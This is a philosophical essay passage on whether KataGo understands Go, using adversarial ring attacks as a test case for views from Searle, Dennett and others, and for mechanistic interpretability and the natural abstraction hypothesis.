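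One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its conversation rather than in its inner workings. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes Block's side and turns his thought experiment into a practical test. Researchers build a system that clearly has no human-like understanding and see whether it can match a model's score. If it can, the score alone is poor evidence that the model understands.

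### Searle's chess room

John Searle devised the Chinese room thought experiment (1980) to argue that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to produce sensible answers without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer also just follows instructions for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that it understands no more than the man does.

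Searle adapted his Chinese room argument to chess in The New York Review of Books, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In this version, a man who doesn't know chess follows instructions for manipulating symbols that stand for positions and moves. If the instructions are good enough, he wins his games without understanding chess. Searle thought neural networks made no difference to the argument, since an ordinary computer can carry out any calculation that a network can.

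The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea of such a room partly to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 about a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without needing to know that the symbols were chess moves. The article raises the question of whether the player is the person, the person together with the instructions, or nobody.

Many critics answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system may understand what he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head, and he still would not understand. But that is hard to imagine for a program like KataGo. A typical layer of its 2022 network has 256 channels and combines patches of three points by three, so for a full board it needs

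256 × 256 × 9 × 361 ≈ 213 million multiplications

At one calculation per second, the man would need nearly seven years to work through a single layer, and the network has dozens. We are confident that nothing in the room understands because we picture a man with a book, but that intuition may not be reliable for a process that takes centuries to evaluate one position. The philosopher David Cole made a related point with a story about conscious brain cells, each of which might wrongly doubt that together they could understand English.

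On Searle's view, KataGo understands nothing, so it doesn't understand rings or any other group of stones. No result on a Go board could have changed his mind, because he would have needed evidence that a machine reproduced the brain's power to cause consciousness.

### Does playing require caring about the rules?

John Haugeland set a different condition in essays collected in *Having Thought* (1998). He thought nobody could grasp a chess piece as an object without a commitment to the rules of chess. A knight can be a carved horse, a bottle cap or a letter on a screen. It is a knight because of how the rules let it move, so anyone who sees it as a knight has to hold it to those rules. If a knight seems to move in a straight line, a chess player looks again or asks whether someone knocked the board. If nothing explains the move, the player won't accept that the game is still chess.

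On this view, KataGo does not understand stones, let alone rings of stones. It never has to insist on a rule, because the program removes illegal moves from its options. When it loses a ring, its estimated chance of winning can fall from 99% to almost zero in one move, but the program has no mechanism for identifying the earlier estimate as a mistake that needs explaining.

The game designer Frank Lantz came to a similar conclusion by thinking about blackjack. A person can play blackjack by following a card that lists the best action for every hand, but the card itself isn't playing. Lantz regards KataGo as an enormously complicated card of this kind. In his view, it keeps losing to the same trick because it can't notice that it is losing, or care. Its developers can do both, and Lantz describes their response as what playing a game looks like. He also expected the flaw to be easy to fix,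 but new ring attacks still beat the network after the developers retrained it.

One could reply to Haugeland that training does hold KataGo to a standard, since it compares each estimate with the actual result and corrects the network. He could answer that the designers chose this standard and the network doesn't care about meeting it. But it seems possible to grasp a position without caring about the game. A bored professional who doesn't mind losing can still see that a ring is dead.

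A program would come closer to meeting Haugeland's condition if it treated a lost ring as a sign that one of its own beliefs was wrong and then searched for the error. The language-model agent that keeps lists of confirmed and rejected rules while it plays ARC-AGI-3 already does something like this. A follower of Haugeland would still ask whether anything is at stake for the agent.

### Does AlphaGo play Go?

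In *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, Holger Lyre (2019) distinguishes two ways a symbol can have meaning. The word "tree" refers to something outside language, and the rules of grammar don't determine what that is. A Go stone doesn't refer to anything outside the game, so its meaning is just its role under the rules. A program that has learned this role therefore has all the meaning that matters within Go.

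But Lyre also considers a stricter standard from Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom rules exist only as part of a shared practice. Wittgenstein imagined a god creating an exact copy of part of England that lasts for two minutes. Someone in it does exactly what an English mathematician does when calculating. Lyre takes Wittgenstein to mean that this person isn't calculating, because the activity isn't part of a practice of mathematics. By this standard, AlphaGo doesn't play Go, because it doesn't take part in the public practice of the game.

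Lyre compares AI systems on three dimensions. These are generality, the ability to organise themselves, above all by learning, and grounding, which is the connection between a system's symbols and the world or a community. He treats grounding as a matter of degree. He places Deep Blue near the bottom on all three dimensions. AlphaGo learned much of its skill by playing against itself, so Lyre thinks Block's objection applies to it far less than to Deep Blue. AlphaZero is more general than AlphaGo, because the same method masters chess, shogi and Go. But neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero has any grounding beyond the roles of the pieces.

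His treatment of AlphaGo is not quite consistent. He grants translation programs some indirect grounding because they learned from texts written by members of a community of speakers. AlphaGo's first network should get the same credit, since it learned from the moves of people in a community of Go players. AlphaGo Zero would get none because it learned from no human games, but it beat AlphaGo 100–0, and it would be odd to conclude that only the weaker program played Go.

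The later ring attack is relevant to the part of Lyre's argument that favours the programs. If a stone's meaning is its role under the rules, KataGo misjudges the meaning of the stones in many large rings. Better judgement of rings would correct this but would not give KataGo a place among Go players. It may already have a small place there, since it plays people on public servers and its developer corrects it when players find a mistake.

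### Dennett and the chess computer

Daniel Dennett thought skill was much better evidence. Someone could predict a chess computer's next move by studying its circuits or code, but it is usually far quicker to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and sees the threats on the board, and to ask what such a player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. If this stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, he argued, the system really has those beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to discover.

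One of his examples was a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The program's code contained no explicit rule to do this, but the complaint correctly described how the program played.

Dennett's intentional stance works for much of a game in which KataGo loses a ring of stones. If we assume that KataGo wants to win and believes the ring is safe, we can predict that it will play elsewhere and won't resign until late. People have false beliefs too, so one mistake is compatible with Dennett's view.

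A systematic blind spot is harder to explain in terms of beliefs, because beliefs should be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks a group is safe because it has enough liberties should think the same after a change that leaves its liberties alone. KataGo's evaluation can change completely when one stone in the ring changes colour, even if no group's liberties change. No sensible set of beliefs about liberties predicts both evaluations. To explain them, Wu had to consider how the network works, and he suggested that it counts some liberties more than once.

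Dennett accepted that the intentional stance sometimes fails, for people as well as machines, and that we then have to look at how the system is built. He would presumably say that KataGo understands Go wherever treating it as a player is useful, and that there may be no exact answer to whether it understands rings. If such failures were common in ordinary games, we would no longer have a good reason to treat it as a player.

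Block's machine is the hardest case for this view, because the stance would work perfectly on it. A reply in Dennett's style is that no such machine could be built, and that anything able to respond so well with limited memory and time would have to organise its knowledge. This is a good reason to treat skill as evidence of understanding in practice, but it does not show that the two are the same.

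### Grasping how things depend on one another

Philosophers who study understanding in science and everyday life usually describe it as seeing how things fit together. Jonathan Kvanvig says it involves grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm emphasises dependence, meaning that someone who understands a system can tell how a change in one part would affect the others.

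In Go, the liberties of two opposing groups often determine which of them wins a race to capture, and so which group lives. A player who grasps this will reassess a group when a liberty that decides the race disappears, but not merely because a ring has closed. KataGo sometimes changes its evaluation when a ring closes and not when the deciding liberty disappears, so on this view it doesn't grasp how a ring's life depends on its liberties. The verdict would change if researchers built sets of unfamiliar rings with different numbers of liberties and found that KataGo's evaluation changed at the right number each time.

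Catherine Elgin points out that good explanations may contain statements that are strictly false. Physicists often treat a gas as if its molecules didn't attract one another, and they understand gases better for it. They also know that this model becomes unreliable at high pressure. If KataGo adds up liberties in a way that works for every shape except a large ring, its method resembles a useful simplification. But KataGo shows no sign that it recognises the method's limits, since its confidence usually stays high until just before the capture.

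A weakness of these accounts is that "grasp" can mean two things. A network can grasp something in the sense that its judgements change with the facts they depend on. But if grasping means consciously seeing why, Searle's objection applies again.

Understanding might also require being able to explain. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a post by the responsible AI research project REINS, objected that AlphaGo's knowledge was entirely implicit, while people can discuss theirs and write it down. Gilbert Ryle drew a similar distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is true. But fluent explanation is also weak evidence of understanding, since a language model might state the rule about liberties perfectly and still lose its stones. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts human experts who can't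 put their skill into words with language models that explain articulately but lack comparable skill.

### Grading understanding by mechanism

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz also start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, but they look for those connections inside the network. They distinguish three levels. The first, conceptual understanding, means having one internal feature for the many forms a thing can take. The second means having a record of the current state of things, like Othello-GPT's internal board. The third and highest, principled understanding, means having a compact method that produces the right answers for a whole class of cases.

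Their best example of the highest level is a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circle with 113 positions. On such a circle, 55 + 71 = 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right as well. Researchers found that it had learned to convert numbers into angles. In simplified form, its score for each possible answer c to the sum a + b is

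score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where the sum is over five values of k. To see why it needs several, take k = 1 and k = 20:

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

For each value of k, some wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one, but the right answer has a clearly higher total. The same method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs the network was not trained on.

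KataGo seems to have a concept of a group, but there is no sign that it has a comparable method for judging rings. To change this conclusion, researchers would have to find a part of the network that counts every liberty once, whatever the group's shape, and show by intervention that KataGo relies on it. Beckmann and Queloz stress that one network can contain both general methods and crude shortcuts, so KataGo might have the right method and fail to use it on some rings. But then we would expect the effects of retraining on one ring to carry over more easily to others.

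A critic could object that a pocket calculator also uses a compact, general method, and hardly anyone thinks it understands arithmetic. One could reply that the network learned its method in training, whereas engineers designed the calculator's. That reply would make understanding depend on a system's history as well as its mechanism.

### A different kind of understanding?

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) suggest that machines may have kinds of understanding that people lack. People form compact models of causes from little data, as when astronomers went from Ptolemy's complicated circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's theory of gravity. Large networks can instead draw on a vast number of correlations.

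A system can score well on a test by using correlations in the data, without understanding the task. The language model BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments, partly because words such as "not" were correlated with the right answers. When researchers removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. But Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether correlations should still be called shortcuts if they gave a machine the same abilities as human understanding, or better ones. They mention AlphaZero's "alien" intuition for chess as a possible example.

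Applied to KataGo, this would mean that it lacks the compact human concept of a liberty but may understand Go in another way. That seems fair for its opening moves, which professionals study because they work, but much less convincing for its handling of rings. Crediting every successful system with its own kind of understanding risks excusing every mistake. In Go, however, the rules determine which stones are captured regardless of how a player thinks, so KataGo is wrong when it estimates a 99% chance of winning from a losing position.

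### Which disagreements are about facts?

If KataGo started defending every ring that could be saved, it might do so with thousands of separate rules for different kinds of ring, or with one method that counts each liberty once. The table applies each view to both cases.

| Would KataGo understand rings? | Thousands of separate rules | One general method |
|---|---|---|
| Block | not if the rules were just stored answers | possibly |
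| Searle | no | no |
| Haugeland | no | no |
| Lyre, by role in the game | yes | yes |
| Lyre, by shared practice | no | no |
| Dennett | yes | yes |
| Kvanvig and Grimm | doubtful, if nothing linked the cases | yes |
| Beckmann and Queloz | only at the lower levels | yes, at the highest level |

Searle and Dennett could agree on every move KataGo will ever make and every number inside its network, and still give opposite answers about whether it understands Go, because they disagree about what counts as understanding. No experiment on KataGo will settle that disagreement. The question still matters, because people give more credit and trust to a system they think understands.

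Whether KataGo uses one method or many is a question of fact, and so is whether it will defend the next unfamiliar ring. Anyone deciding how far to rely on the program needs to know the second, whether or not they call it understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a way to separate these factual disagreements from disagreements about the word. It proposes a general framework in which people specify the questions a system must answer and what counts as a good answer or explanation. Once they have agreed on those for rings, they can test the program.

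### What a failure can show

Losing one ring-shaped group shows that KataGo doesn't judge every group correctly, but not that it has no grasp of liberties. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure rarely rules out an ability if something else better explains the failure. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a child fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question.

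*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that researchers doubt a language model's successes much more readily than its failures. But the usual excuses for failure are weak in the case of KataGo's rings, because it had trained under the same rules and, in some games, had ten million visits per move.

How much we can learn from a failure depends on which claims we are comparing. The invented figures below show how likely two results would be under three accounts of KataGo.

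| What KataGo grasps | Loses a ring it could have saved | Judges the group correctly after someone cuts the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Liberties on any shape | 5% | 95% |
| Liberties on common shapes only | 90% | 95% |
| Nothing about liberties | 95% | 50% |

Losing a ring is 18 times as likely with a partial grasp as with a general one, so a loss is strong evidence against a general grasp. But it hardly distinguishes a partial grasp from none. Each correct judgement of a cut ring is 1.9 times as likely with a partial grasp as with none, so ten independent ones would favour a partial grasp by about 600 to 1 (1.9^10). Wu found that cutting the ring removed the error in many positions, so a partial grasp fits the evidence much better than none.

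The adversary's win rate is a poor measure of how often KataGo is wrong overall, because the adversary searched for positions where it fails. How much the failure matters also depends on the question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes this point about BERT, whose failures on some sets of sentences matter much more if the question is whether it understands language in general. Similarly, the ring matters much more to whether KataGo has learned what a liberty is than to whether it can beat a professional in an ordinary game.

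### Do learners converge on the same concepts?

Perhaps KataGo correctly computes some other quantity that matches liberties on every shape except large rings, in which case it may be odd to say that it is wrong about liberties. Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about arithmetic. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past answers don't show which they meant.

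Beckmann and Queloz discuss a theory on which an internal feature represents whatever training selected it to track, and is in error when it responds to something else. This theory may not give a definite answer for KataGo, because large rings whose safety is in doubt are so rare that training hardly favored a correct count over one that fails only on those rings.

This puzzle bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, an idea from AI safety research that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts, such as "tree", because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. If that were true, it would be easier to know what an AI system's concepts meant. Liberties look like an ideal case for the hypothesis, since Go has few basic concepts and its rules define them exactly. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* says its author had been certain that strong programs would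 learn liberties reliably, and it counts the ring attack as a point against the hypothesis.

One reader commented that the near miss was so damaging because, under the hypothesis, a natural concept should attract learners away from slightly different ones, but KataGo had settled on a concept very close to liberties. Another replied that KataGo had almost learned the natural concept and only needed to become more robust. A third had the opposite intuition from the author's and saw the attack as one more step in finding natural concepts. The author wondered whether this reader thought so because people can describe the attack in terms of live groups and capturing races. The adversary could instead have won through a series of odd moves with no strategy that anyone could describe.

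Wu's reply in the same thread weakens the argument against the hypothesis. His two ways of counting liberties, the set of empty points and the running total, are both simple and almost impossible to tell apart in normal play. Which one is more natural depends on whether a learner has to limit its definitions or its memory use.

*Adversarial policies in Go* lists five programs besides KataGo that are vulnerable to ring attacks. So the programs seem to have converged on a concept that differs from the human one. This supports the idea that learners end up with similar concepts, but it is evidence against the hope that those concepts will match ours. The support for the first idea is limited, though, because the programs are alike in design and the open ones learned by much the same method.

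A better test would use learners that differ more. Researchers could train one Go program on games in which large rings are common from the start, and another that repeats a single calculation as often as needed. If both learned to count each liberty once, that would suggest the human concept is natural for any learner with enough reason to find it. If each learned a different approximation of that concept, the case against the hypothesis would be much stronger.
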